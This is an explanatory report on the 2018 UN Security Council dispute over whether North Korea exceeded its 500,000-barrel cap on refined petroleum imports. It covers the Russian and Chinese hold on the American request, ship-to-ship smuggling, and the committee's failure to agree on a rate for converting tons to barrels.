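# The 2018 dispute over whether North Korea exceeded the UN cap on refined petroleum imports

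## The oil cap and the committee that was to apply it

Since the start of 2018 the United Nations has limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. Refined petroleum includes petrol, diesel, kerosene and heavy fuel oil; crude oil has a separate limit. According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post (2018), the United States told the UN committee on North Korea sanctions in July 2018 that the country had already broken the cap by taking on fuel from other ships at sea. It asked the committee to declare the cap exceeded and to order a stop to all further deliveries that year. Russia and China blocked the request and called the evidence insufficient.

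Nobody had measured how much refined petroleum North Korea imported in total. Supplying governments had reported some of the fuel, and the United States estimated the rest from tanker movements and assumptions about how full the tankers were. Council members also disagreed about the law, particularly which fuel counted towards the cap and who could announce a breach. Anyone enforcing a treaty limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence would probably have the same problem, because they too would have to estimate whether the limit had been breached.

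### From no limit to 500,000 barrels

The UN Security Council, a body of 15 states, can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. It has sanctioned North Korea since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. For the first decade, the sanctions mostly covered weapons, money and North Korean exports. The Council banned sales of aviation and rocket fuel to North Korea in 2016 but did not restrict ordinary diesel and petrol until 2017.

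That changed after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in early September 2017. On 11 September all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2375 (2017)*, which set the first cap on refined products, of 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and then 2 million barrels a year from 1 January 2018. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, wanted to reduce the government's ability to fuel and pay for its nuclear programme. South Korea's representative argued that heavier sanctions were the only way to bring Pyongyang back to negotiations, because it was refusing to talk to anyone. China and Russia also voted in favour, but both pressed their joint plan for talks and wanted assurances that Washington was not trying to topple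 the North Korean government.

Haley said the resolution would reduce the supply of gas, diesel and heavy fuel oil by almost 50 per cent. A statement from her mission, quoted the next day in *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports* (von Hippel and Hayes 2017), put the cut at over 55 per cent of refined products and about 30 per cent of all oil. If 2 million barrels remained after a 55 per cent cut, North Korea had been importing roughly 4.4 million barrels a year. A cut of just under half would put the figure a little below 4 million. The two statements may cover slightly different products, which could explain the gap. Still, American officials were working from a rough idea of North Korea's consumption before any dispute about it began.

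The 2-million-barrel limit never took effect. North Korea launched another ballistic missile on 28 November 2017, and on 22 December the UN Security Council responded by adopting *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, again unanimously. The resolution set the annual cap at 500,000 barrels, which had previously been the allowance for one quarter. The new cap was nearly nine-tenths lower than the 4.4 million barrels implied by the American statement. It comes to about 1,370 barrels a day, or some three litres a year for each of the country's roughly 25 million people.

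The December vote was fairly cooperative. Haley thanked the Chinese delegation for working on the text, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). China's Wu Haitao called the resolution the unanimous position of the international community, but also criticised unilateral sanctions. Russia's Vladimir Safronkov complained about last-minute changes to the draft and said the sponsors had not heeded some Russian concerns. Both governments still voted for the cap and all the procedures attached to it. The Council also warned that further nuclear or long-range missile tests would bring further limits on petroleum.

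### Paragraph 5, step by step

The refined petroleum cap is in paragraph 5 of resolution 2397, a single sentence that fills most of a page. The Council banned all supplies of refined petroleum to North Korea and then made an exception for amounts up to the cap, rather than setting a simple quota.

All states must prevent the direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer of refined petroleum products to North Korea from their territory, by their nationals or on their ships and aircraft. The December text added pipelines, rail lines and vehicles to the ships and aircraft named in September. North Korea itself must not procure such products, so both the buyer and the supplying side violate the ban when an illegal delivery takes place.

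Then comes the exemption. The ban does not apply to refined products "in the aggregate amount of up to 500,000 barrels" in each twelve-month period from 1 January 2018. "Aggregate" means that all suppliers draw on one allowance. No country has a share of its own, so every barrel that one supplier delivers leaves less room for the others. The Council attached three conditions:

- The supplying state must notify the sanctions committee every thirty days of the amount it has delivered, with information about all the parties to the transaction.
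- The deal must not involve anyone associated with North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes or with other prohibited activities. This takes in people and companies on the sanctions list, those acting for them, and anyone helping to evade sanctions.
- The fuel must be exclusively for the "livelihood purposes" of North Koreans and must have no connection with raising revenue for the weapons programmes.

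On a literal reading, a delivery that fails any one of these conditions falls outside the exemption and is banned, however much of the year's allowance is left. A cargo that smugglers pump into a North Korean tanker in January, and that no government ever reports, is therefore entirely illegal. The United States could show that without the cap. It hoped to use the cap to stop the open, reported deliveries as well, which in 2018 came from China and Russia. Those deliveries would have to stop if smuggled fuel counted against the shared allowance and used it up, but whether it counted was one of the points in dispute.

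To keep suppliers from collectively exceeding the cap, the Council set up a series of warnings. The sanctions committee's secretary must notify all states when the total "sold, supplied, or transferred" reaches 75 per cent of the cap, or 375,000 barrels, and again at 90 per cent, or 450,000. At 95 per cent, or 475,000 barrels, the Secretary must notify them a final time and tell them to stop deliveries immediately for the rest of the year. This order comes 25,000 barrels before the cap is reached, presumably because some cargoes will already be on their way. Paragraph 5 gives this job to the Secretary and does not mention a committee vote. The Council also did not specify where the Secretary should get the total, and states later drew opposite conclusions from that omission.

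The UN Security Council told the committee to publish the amounts on its website by month and by source country, and to update them in real time "as it receives notifications from Member States". States are supposed to check this table to see how much more they can supply under the cap. The table can show only reported deliveries, and in practice it was not quite in real time. *China, Russia continue oil shipments to North Korea* (NK News, 2018) describes one update that added Chinese deliveries for June together with Russian deliveries for April and May. A supplier checking the table could therefore be a month or two behind even on the fuel that governments had declared.

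Paragraph 4 of the same resolution sets a separate cap on crude oil of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons in twelve months, with a report every 90 days. The refined cap is stated only in barrels, which caused trouble once suppliers began reporting their deliveries by weight.

### Transfers at sea

In a ship-to-ship transfer, two vessels come alongside each other at sea and one pumps its cargo into the other. Oil companies routinely do this lawfully, for instance when a large tanker cannot enter a shallow port. Smugglers use it because fuel can leave port with papers for a permitted destination, then change hands where no customs officer is watching. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers American sanctions, warned shipping companies that such transfers can hide a cargo's origin or destination. It counted 24 North Korean tankers capable of them.

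The Council had already restricted ship-to-ship transfers in September 2017. Paragraph 11 of resolution 2375 requires states to prohibit their nationals, companies and flagged ships from taking part in or facilitating ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels of any goods going to or from North Korea. The paragraph does not cover a foreign-flagged tanker that loads fuel from another foreign-flagged ship and carries it to a North Korean port, although the general ban on unreported fuel does.

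When the Council agreed on the cap of 500,000 barrels in December, it knew that some fuel was reaching North Korea outside the reporting system, despite the ban. In paragraph 9 of resolution 2397, it noted "with great concern" that North Korea was obtaining petroleum illegally through ship-to-ship transfers. It required states to seize any vessel in their ports that they had reasonable grounds to believe was involved, and allowed them to do the same in their territorial waters. But it did not include a method in paragraph 5 for counting the illegally transferred fuel.

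In March 2018 the UN Panel of Experts, the Council's own investigators, described the transfers as a multi-million-dollar business involving brokers and ship charterers in several countries, along with trading companies and oil suppliers that did not know where their product ended up. The notification system relied on governments to report deliveries, and even an honest government would have none to report if its exporters had been deceived.

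### The investigators

The Panel was the only body in the system whose job was to investigate. The Council created it in June 2009, and from 2013 it had up to eight members, whom the Secretary-General appointed in consultation with the sanctions committee. In 2018 its eight members came from the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and from Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Each specialised in a field such as maritime transport, finance or customs.

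Its mandate, as the UN Security Council lists it, was to gather and analyse information on how states carried out the sanctions, "in particular, on incidents of non-compliance", to recommend action, and to deliver a midterm and a final report each year. Paragraph 5 added a duty to monitor the petroleum rules closely. The committee's annual report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), records 387 letters in the year and visits to 17 countries, not including North Korea.

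The Panel had no power to make rulings. It worked under the committee's direction, and its reports went to the committee before they went to the Council. It also had no fixed standard of proof. A Harvard Law School primer on such expert bodies (2024) describes their working methods as ad hoc and flexible, "including with respect to evidentiary standards". This flexibility probably helps in most investigations, since people who hide cargoes rarely leave complete records. It becomes a problem when one government calls the evidence overwhelming and another calls it thin, because there is no set standard to judge it against.

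The Panel no longer exists because Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, which ran out on 30 April 2024. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, records this in its *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024).

### How the Committee decides

The UN Security Council set up the sanctions committee in October 2006 under resolution 1718, and it is known as the 1718 Committee. It consists of the same 15 states as the Council, usually represented by more junior diplomats. Karel van Oosterom, the Dutch ambassador, chaired it in 2018. One of the tasks the Council lists for it is to "take appropriate action on information regarding alleged violations". This broad wording leaves open whether the Committee may, or must, declare that North Korea has exceeded the cap.

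The Committee decides by consensus, which gives small states a power they lack in the Council itself. Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) notes that in a sanctions committee "all 15 members have vetoes". The Committee can still act, and on 30 March 2018, less than four months before the American request, it put 27 vessels under sanctions in one day.

The Committee handles most of its business outside meetings. In 2018 it met seven times in informal consultations and did much of its other work in writing, through what UN diplomats call the no-objection procedure. The chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes if no member objects in time. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) summarises the Committee's guidelines, which normally allow five working days for objections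 and a shorter period in urgent cases, "but usually no less than two working days". Because silence counts as agreement, routine matters can pass quickly, and a government can accept a decision without explicitly endorsing it.

A member that opposes a proposal can object, which prevents the consensus needed for a decision, or place a hold, which is a request for more time to consider the matter. The proposal cannot pass while the hold lasts. Under the guidelines, a hold should normally last no more than six months, but a member can ask for up to three more months in "extraordinary circumstances". The Committee adopted this limit in December 2014, when many other sanctions committees already had one, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2015).

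A hold has the same effect as a veto for as long as it lasts, and people often call it one, but any of the Council's 15 members can place a hold, while only the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A hold also only suspends a proposal, whereas a veto defeats it in a recorded vote. Members place holds in correspondence among diplomats, and they need not argue that the proposal is wrong, only that they want more time or information. In the Council, no member can veto a procedural decision. In December 2014 China and Russia both voted against putting human rights in North Korea on the Council's agenda and lost, because the question was procedural and eleven members were in favour. The Committee has no similar way to override a single member that keeps objecting.

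Some committees allow a blocked proposal to be referred to the Security Council. Under the guidelines that the UN Security Council (2023) published for its Haiti committee, the chair first consults the members who disagree and may then refer the matter to the Council. This might overcome an objection from a small elected member, but Russia or China could still veto the proposal in the Council.

The time limits on a hold are a weaker safeguard for this cap than they appear. The allowance resets every 1 January, and the order the United States wanted would have applied only to the rest of the year. Russia and China placed their holds in July. A hold that starts then and runs for the ordinary six months lasts into the following January, too late for the order to stop any of the year's deliveries.

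## The American request and the Russian and Chinese hold, July to December 2018

The American request came one month after Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 for the first summit between the United States and North Korea. The two leaders signed a declaration promising better relations and work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. They did not define that phrase or set a timetable, according to Security Council Report's *August 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). North Korea had stopped testing missiles by then, and Security Council members disagreed about whether it should get anything in return.

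Russia and China wanted sanctions on North Korea eased. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had met Kim on 31 May and afterwards called for a gradual lifting of sanctions. After the Singapore summit, China proposed a Council statement expressing "willingness to adjust the measures", but the United States blocked it, according to unnamed diplomats cited in AFP's *Russia, China urge delay as US seeks to cut off oil* (2018). Washington wanted to keep every sanction until North Korea had disarmed. A fuel cut-off would have increased the pressure when Moscow and Beijing wanted to reduce it. All three governments therefore had political reasons to welcome or resist the American figures, whether or not the figures were accurate.

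### What the United States asked for

On 6 July the United States told the Panel of Experts that North Korea had breached the cap. The Panel's March 2019 report, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), gives this date. American officials said that North Korean tankers had called at North Korean ports at least 89 times between 1 January and 30 May, probably to deliver fuel from ship-to-ship transfers. They wanted sales to stop because "in our estimation" the country had passed its quota. The Panel could investigate the claim but not order a halt to fuel sales, and on 12 July the United States took the matter to the 1718 Committee, which had the power to order one.

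Most of what outsiders know about the request comes from news agencies that saw the documents. Taken together, their reports contain five elements:

- The Committee would declare that North Korea had violated the quota.
- It would send an urgent note to all UN member states telling them so, according to Reuters.
- It would also tell the general public. This appears in the report by AP and in VOA News' *Russia, China Delay US Push for Halt of Refined Petroleum* (2018), but not in the others.
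- It would "order an immediate halt to all transfers of refined petroleum products", a phrase that AFP's *US asks UN to cut off oil products to North Korea* (2018) takes from the American letter.
- It would act to prevent ship-to-ship transfers. Only AP lists this as a separate request.

Only the halt would have had a practical effect, because it would also have stopped the reported deliveries from China and Russia. American officials pointed out that both countries were still selling, and wrote that "these sales and any other transfer must immediately stop". AFP noted that China, which supplies most of North Korea's energy, would have had to do most of the enforcing. In effect, the United States was asking the Committee to issue, based on an American estimate, the same order that the Committee's Secretary must send when deliveries reach 95 per cent of the cap.

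Security Council Report describes a milder request, for a statement telling states of the breach and calling on them to enforce the sanctions. A supplier could respond to such a general call by saying that its own sales were within the rules. AFP quotes the letter, so its version is probably closer to what the United States asked for.

AFP wrote that North Korea had received "at least" 759,793 barrels, but this was the middle of three American scenarios. The lowest was 506,529 barrels, just above the cap, and the highest was 1,367,628. Reuters reported that 89 tankers had brought in fuel, but the Americans had counted 89 port calls. OFAC had counted only 24 North Korean tankers capable of ship-to-ship transfers.

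### The hold of 19 July

The Committee handled the request under its no-objection procedure. AFP reported on 12 July that members would have five days to consider it and that observers expected China and Russia to block it. If only working days are counted, that period ended on Thursday 19 July, and AP gives midday as the deadline. Two diplomats told AP that Russia placed a hold shortly before noon. A diplomat, possibly one of the same two, said that China quickly supported the hold.

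These details come from people who refused to be named because Committee communications are supposed to be private. The main facts are better established, since the American ambassador said publicly the next day that China and Russia had blocked the request. Security Council Report wrote at the end of July that Russia had taken the lead, with Chinese support, and presented this as part of a recent change. For many years the United States and China had negotiated the Council's decisions on North Korea largely between themselves, but Russia had become more active over the previous year.

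The Russian and Chinese missions explained the hold in emails seen by AFP. Both asked for more information, and neither wrote that the American estimate was wrong. The Russian mission wrote that it was "seeking additional information on every single case" of transfer that the United States claimed, and put the word "illegal" in inverted commas. The Chinese mission asked for "additional factual information" so that all states could study the matter and make a judgment.

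Russia and China formally delayed the request. Some journalists reported it that way, while others wrote that the two countries had "blocked" it. Under the Committee's guidelines, six months was the normal maximum for a hold, although diplomats who spoke to AP described the six months as automatic. Russia could have lifted the hold in August if the American answers had satisfied it.

It is hard to say how reasonable the demand for information was. The United States had already supplied a table with the tanker, port and month for each of the 89 calls. But it had sent only a few photographs, and for most of the calls it was inferring that the tanker had earlier taken on fuel at sea. A government about to cut off its own exporters could reasonably want more evidence. Whether it needed information on every case depends on how full the tankers were. On the lowest American scenario, counting only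 smuggled fuel, removing two average port calls would have brought the total below the cap, while on the middle scenario it would have taken about thirty.

### Haley and Pompeo respond

Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, briefed Council members in New York the next day on his talks in Pyongyang earlier that month. The meeting lasted about an hour. South Korea's foreign minister chaired it at her country's mission, and Japan also attended. Afterwards Pompeo and Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, spoke to reporters.

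Pompeo (2018), in *Remarks With Permanent Representative to the United Nations Nikki Haley*, said North Korea was smuggling in petroleum at a level that "far exceeds the quotas" and that illegal ship-to-ship transfers had happened at least 89 times in five months. Haley repeated the number and said there were photographs to prove it. Both went further than the American submission, which counted 89 port arrivals by tankers that had "likely" delivered smuggled fuel. Security Council Report then repeated Pompeo's version, describing 89 transfers that the United States had recorded.

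Haley rejected the request for more evidence. "We don't need any more information," she said. "The sanctions committee has what it needs." She asked whether China and Russia were telling the world that they wanted to keep supplying the oil.

Pompeo was gentler towards Russia. Trump had met Vladimir Putin earlier that week and said afterwards that Putin would help on North Korea, so a reporter asked whether Russia was now going back on its word. Pompeo replied that the Russians had "done many things to enforce these sanctions" and that the United States was grateful. He added that if any country was failing to enforce them, the United States would provide the information for the whole world to see. This was hard to reconcile with Haley's view that the Committee already had enough information. The United States sent more in September.

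### Russia's note of 30 July

Ten days later Russia wrote to the Panel asking for clarification of the American projection, which was consistent with its earlier request for information. It also made the new argument that there were no grounds for suspending deliveries because, according to the numbers reported to the Committee, North Korea had not officially reached the cap.

If only reported deliveries count, even a photograph and a bill of lading for all 89 smuggling cases could not have shown that North Korea had exceeded the cap, because the official total would not have changed. Russia was therefore asking for evidence while taking a legal position that would make the evidence irrelevant. It may have meant these as alternative arguments, as lawyers often do. The word "officially" also left open whether some other finding could make a breach official.

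Relations worsened in August, when the United States imposed its own sanctions on Russian ships and shipping companies that it accused of taking part in ship-to-ship transfers, as Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* records. The cap also became part of a separate dispute over the Panel's midterm report, because Russia objected to the report's claim that North Korea had exceeded the limit, according to an unnamed diplomatic source from AFP's reporting cited in DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report*.

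### The second submission and the open meeting of 17 September

The United States held the Council's rotating presidency in September, and on 17 September Haley chaired a public meeting on the North Korea sanctions. That day her government also sent the Committee a second submission.

The Americans had now counted another 59 tanker deliveries between 1 June and 18 August, for a total of 148. They added images and diagrams of several deliveries and three scenarios for the volume delivered, all well above the cap. In July the United States had said that the tankers were "likely" to deliver smuggled fuel, but in September it stated that all 148 port calls had involved such deliveries. No government had reported any of this fuel to the Committee. The United States blamed the continuing problem on "the inaction of the 1718 Committee and the objections raised by Russia and China". It said that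 the evidence should remove any remaining doubts and that all further transfers "must be halted, period".

According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018), Haley spoke for the United States after a briefing by Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN under-secretary-general for political affairs. Haley estimated that North Korea had obtained more than 800,000 barrels in eight months, but said the United States believed the actual figure was four times the annual quota. In July she had criticised both Russia and China. This time she told the Council that "Russia prevented the Committee from declaring" a breach and did not mention China, although the written submission of the same day named both. Most of her speech was a list of accusations against Russia. She argued that Russia wanted to ease sanctions partly to build a railway link through North Korea to a port in South Korea.

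Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, answered that Russia had asked the United States for more information and evidence on the quota and had been waiting two months for it. "Who is cheating the international community?" he asked. He complained that the United States gave no justification for its requests to the Committee because it expected other states to accept them as the absolute truth. He did not say how much fuel he thought North Korea had received. He also proposed temporary exemptions from the sanctions for joint projects between the two Koreas, and criticised the United States for blocking even a short press statement welcoming the diplomacy.

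Haley told the Council that a Russian tanker, the *Patriot*, had helped North Korea evade sanctions in April by transferring fuel at sea to a ship on the UN sanctions list. Nebenzia replied that the Panel itself had found no violation by the *Patriot*. Haley was right that the fuel had gone to a listed ship, but the Panel's report of March 2019, as the Security Council published it, supports Nebenzia. The buyer, the *Wan Heng 11*, broke the petroleum rules, and an image showed it in the North Korean port of Nampo five days after the transfer. But neither ship flew the North Korean flag, and the Panel concluded that the *Patriot* had violated neither paragraph 5 of resolution 2397 nor the ban on ship-to-ship transfers. It recommended that the Committee close this gap by barring listed ships from such transfers with any foreign vessel.

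China's ambassador, Ma Zhaoxu, said that China had always fulfilled its obligations, had regularly reported its deliveries of crude oil and refined products, and would never allow its citizens or companies to break the resolutions. He thought the Council should consider using the provisions that allow it to relax sanctions as North Korea makes progress. He did not discuss the American estimate or say whether North Korea had exceeded the cap.

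Britain was the only other member to endorse the American conclusion, and its ambassador, Karen Pierce, said that North Korea had "likely" breached the cap. Japan, which attended as a guest, was firmer. It shared the American view and wanted all states to stop supplying refined petroleum immediately. France, Sweden, Poland and the Netherlands all condemned North Korea's evasion of sanctions, and several of them mentioned petroleum, but none said that North Korea had exceeded the 500,000-barrel cap. South Korea, also a guest, called for full implementation of the sanctions alongside diplomacy and did not mention the cap.

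Nine months after the Council had unanimously adopted the cap, Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador said that all Council members needed to agree on how to calculate the quantity of refined oil that North Korea may import in each twelve-month period, and warned that the lack of agreement was likely to hinder the resolution. Kazakhstan, speaking about the Panel's report, said it was imperative to ensure "full proof" of the facts and statistical data. Peru expressed concern about "discrepancies" in how states were complying with the petroleum limits. These governments were not ready to adopt the American figures, though they did not defend North Korea's smuggling.

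Members also disagreed about procedure. Poland, one of the Committee's two vice-chairs, complained that the guidelines for sanctions committees often left the chair no room to act, even on procedural questions, and that members could easily use this to obstruct the work. Equatorial Guinea, the other vice-chair, wanted the Committee to keep deciding by consensus. Kuwait acknowledged that many of the Council's working methods urgently needed to change but said that members had to use the established ones until then.

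### Russia asks for a Panel investigation

Russia replied to the second submission on 21 September, in a communication to the Committee that the Panel quotes in its March 2019 report. Russia called the American material "fragmentary information" and described the estimate as the result of computer modelling. It said that neither was enough for the Committee to stop all refined petroleum exports to North Korea until the end of the year, and that there first had to be "a full investigation and corresponding conclusions of the Panel of Experts".

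This answer was more constructive than the note of 30 July because it described how the Committee might accept that North Korea had exceeded the cap. But the Panel had delivered its midterm report in early August, and its next regular report was not due until early 2019. In that report, which reached the Committee on 1 February, the Panel wrote that it lacked the "definitive evidence" to conclude that North Korea had breached the cap. By then the order the United States wanted would have lapsed.

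At a ministerial meeting on 27 September, Lavrov and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, urged the Council to consider easing sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). Lavrov said that North Korea's positive steps should be rewarded. Pompeo, who was presiding, insisted on full enforcement until North Korea had completely disarmed. For Russia and China, a UN order to cut off all refined fuel would have been a step backwards, regardless of how much the tankers had delivered.

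### What the Committee could still agree on

The Committee kept working throughout the dispute. On 6 August, less than three weeks after the hold, it adopted guidelines for aid organisations that needed exemptions from the sanctions, and over the year it approved 15 exemption requests, according to its annual report to the UN Security Council. On 16 October it added three vessels to the sanctions list under provisions that require states to deregister listed ships and bar them from their ports. The United States, Russia and China could each have blocked any of these decisions by objecting.

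Listing a ship is probably easier to agree on than declaring a breach, because it depends on evidence about that ship and doesn't require knowing how much fuel North Korea received in total or deciding which deliveries count. A listing also mostly hurts one owner, while a breach declaration would have stopped lawful sales by China and Russia. Even so, Haley complained in September that Russia had consistently blocked American proposals to list the *Patriot* and other ships.

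### When the hold ran out

A six-month hold from 19 July could have lasted until 19 January 2019, or until 19 April with the longest extension the guidelines allow.

In the Haiti committee, a matter still pending after six months counts as approved unless the member that placed the hold has formally objected, under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023). If the North Korea committee had a similar rule, Russia would have needed to formally object, rather than just ask for more time, to block approval. Even a declaration too late to stop any deliveries would have set a precedent for counting smuggled oil, so Russia and China had a reason to prevent it.

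There seems to be no public account of what happened on 19 January. The Committee mentioned neither the American request nor the hold in its annual report for 2018. Security Council Report reviewed the events of January in its February 2019 forecast but did not mention the hold or any decision on the request. The closest is Dhaka Tribune's *Russia, China block US effort to halt North Korea fuel deliveries* (2019), published that June, which reported that Russia and China had questioned the American data in 2018 and that the Committee had taken no action.

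## Official delivery reports and the missing conversion rate

In July 2018, Russia wrote that North Korea had not officially reached the cap. It was relying on the only running total the Committee kept, which came from the suppliers' own reports, and Russia was right according to those figures. Russia and China together declared 18,728 tons of refined products for the first half of 2018. That is between 120,000 and 157,000 barrels, less than a third of the year's allowance.

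The range is wide because both governments reported by weight, while the Council had set the cap by volume. Converting between them requires a conversion rate, the number of barrels taken to equal one metric ton. The Committee's members had still not agreed on a rate at the end of 2020. Without one, the Committee's Secretary had no accepted way to tell when deliveries had reached 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the cap, and so when to warn suppliers or tell them to stop.

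### The declared tonnages

In its March 2019 report to the UN Security Council, the Panel listed what the two suppliers had declared for each month of 2018. China reported 19,200.400 tons and Russia 22,258.315, a total of 41,458.715 tons. The monthly amounts ranged from 570 tons in January to 6,306 in November. The Panel had no Russian figure for December, so the total was probably too low.

Declared deliveries rose by more than a third in 2019, to 56,206.92 tons, then fell to 17,294.146 tons in the first eight months of 2020, when North Korea had closed its borders against the coronavirus. These totals come from Talmon and Dickmann-Peña (2020), *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council*, an analysis by a Bonn professor of international law and a law student. They write that, according to the Committee's website, only Russia and China had notified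 any deliveries.

Sierra Leone sent one notification, in December 2019, when the head of its maritime administration wrote to the Committee's chair about fuel that five tankers under its flag had taken to North Korea. The Panel told the UN Security Council in March 2020 that Sierra Leone had missed the thirty-day deadline for all of these shipments, and that at least four of the five ships had made other deliveries that it had not reported. Sierra Leone is a flag of convenience, meaning that foreign owners register ships there but otherwise have little to do with the country. Its government may well have learned of the deliveries only after investigators did.

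### Why a ton has no fixed number of barrels

A barrel is a unit of volume equal to 42 US gallons, or about 159 litres. A cubic metre holds about 6.29 barrels, so a product's conversion rate in barrels per ton is 6.29 divided by its density in tons per cubic metre. Residual fuel oil, the heavy liquid left over from refining that ships and power stations burn, has a density of about 0.98, which gives 6.4 barrels per ton. Gasoline has a density of about 0.75, which gives 8.4. A thousand tons of gasoline therefore counts as 8,400 barrels against the cap, while a thousand tons of fuel oil counts as 6,400.

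In its March 2020 report the Panel mentioned both of these rates and two others that might serve as an average. The oil company BP publishes a rate of 8.0 for a "product basket", a typical mix of refined products. Paragraph 4 of resolution 2397 sets the Council's limit on crude oil at 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons, which implies a rate of 7.619. The Panel used 7.619 for its calculation, which had the advantage that Russia and China had both voted for that rate, though as a rate for crude. The United States used 7.7 in its estimates of smuggled fuel.

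These averages were approximations, because an exact conversion depended on what the suppliers had sent. The Panel noted that the density of the products "has not been recorded". Within the Panel, "a couple of experts" disagreed with the basis for the calculation.

The definition of a ton was also unsettled. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms, but an American short ton is 907, so using short tons would reduce the number of barrels by about 9 per cent. The Panel therefore asked the Committee in 2019 to define the ton as well as the conversion rate. It probably did so only for completeness, since Russia and China both use metric tons.

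### Which warnings were due

The table shows the declared tonnages converted to barrels at each of the four rates, with the share of the 500,000-barrel cap in brackets. The 2018 and 2019 figures are based on the totals available by the end of 2020.

| Barrels per ton | 2018 | 2019 | January to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (residual fuel oil) | 265,336 (53.1%) | 359,724 (71.9%) | 110,683 (22.1%) |
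| 7.619 (crude oil limit) | 315,876 (63.2%) | 428,243 (85.6%) | 131,765 (26.4%) |
| 8.0 (product basket) | 331,670 (66.3%) | 449,655 (89.9%) | 138,353 (27.7%) |
| 8.4 (gasoline) | 348,253 (69.7%) | 472,138 (94.4%) | 145,271 (29.1%) |

None of the rates in the table brings the 2018 deliveries to 375,000 barrels, the level at which the Secretary must send the first warning. That would take just over 9 barrels per tonne, more than the rate for pure gasoline. The missing rate therefore made no difference to the dispute if only declared fuel counted. If smuggled fuel also counted, the declared deliveries left room under the cap for between 152,000 and 235,000 barrels of it, depending on the rate. The choice of rate could then matter, but much less than the assumptions about how full the smugglers' tankers were. The highest conversion rate is 31 per cent above the lowest, while the highest American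 scenario for smuggled fuel in July 2018 was 2.7 times the lowest.

In 2019 the conversion rate did affect which warnings the Secretary had to send. At 6.4 barrels per ton, no warning was due. At 7.619 the first was due, and at 8.4, the rate for gasoline, the second was due as well. The basket rate of 8.0 puts the total 345 barrels below the threshold for the second warning, less than a small tanker carries. At the gasoline rate, deliveries ended the year 2,862 barrels below the 475,000 at which the Secretary must tell all states to stop deliveries. A rate of 8.46 would have put the total above that level.

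At least the first warning was probably due in 2019. For no warning to be due, the average conversion rate had to be below 6.67 barrels per tonne, close to the rate for pure fuel oil. China exported mostly heavy products, but it supplied only about 40 per cent of the tonnage. Even if all of China's exports converted at 6.4, the rest would have had to average less than 6.9, so Russia would also have had to send mostly heavy oil.

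Even with a timely conversion rate, the count would have been incomplete because some tonnages were reported late. In January 2020 the Panel could count only 53,625.568 tons for 2019, since Russia had reported only through November. The later total is 2,581 tons higher, which at the basket rate raises the year's deliveries from 85.8 to 89.9 per cent of the cap. If the late figure had taken the total past 95 per cent, the Secretary's order to stop would have reached suppliers after the year had ended and a new allowance had begun.

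### The argument over a rate

The Panel first recommended in its March 2019 report that the Committee agree on a single conversion rate for all refined products. It repeated this a year later and added that the Committee should publish each delivery in barrels as soon as a supplier reported it. The Committee did not act on either recommendation that year.

Russia and China then used the lack of a rate to dispute others' estimates. In July 2020, when 43 states asked the Committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded the cap, the two governments replied that they reported in tons and that the Committee had still not settled how to convert tons to barrels. According to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, they called any attempt to convert the amounts "ill-founded". The objection was weak when applied to their own deliveries, because the choice of rate from the table would have changed the declared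 amount for the first eight months of that year by no more than about 35,000 barrels.

Germany chaired the Committee in 2019 and 2020, and its ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, tried to broker an agreement. The Committee's guidelines allow the chair to bring a matter to the Security Council when attempts at consensus fail. Heusgen did so on 17 November 2020. Speaking to reporters afterwards in unusually direct terms for a sanctions committee chair, he said that Russia and China had been "stalling the process" for three years and were "politicising this topic", even though it "should not be a complicated matter to solve". As a result, he said, "the UN cannot determine conclusively whether the cap has been reached". He said the Council broadly supported settling the matter, but China and Russia had stalled again that day.

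A spokesperson for China's UN mission answered that the resolution did not specify a unit of measurement, that the negotiations involved "complicated technical issues", and that it was normal for the parties to differ. The spokesperson accused Germany of misusing the chair "by continuously interrupting the ongoing in-depth exchange" and said this would never bring the Committee closer to agreement.

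Heusgen said that states were obliged to report their deliveries in barrels, but in paragraph 5 the UN Security Council required them only to notify "the amount" every thirty days, without naming a unit. China's reading is therefore consistent with the text. However, the cap is in barrels, so when a supplier reports in tons without naming the product, it is impossible to work out exactly how much of the cap remains, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting.

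Converting the figures to barrels posed a real but small technical difficulty. A Russian or Chinese exporter knows what it has loaded and can look up or measure the density, so the two governments were better placed than anyone else to do the conversion. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña point out that energy companies in both countries use standard industry rates, and that neither government proposed its own rate or explained why it could not report in barrels.

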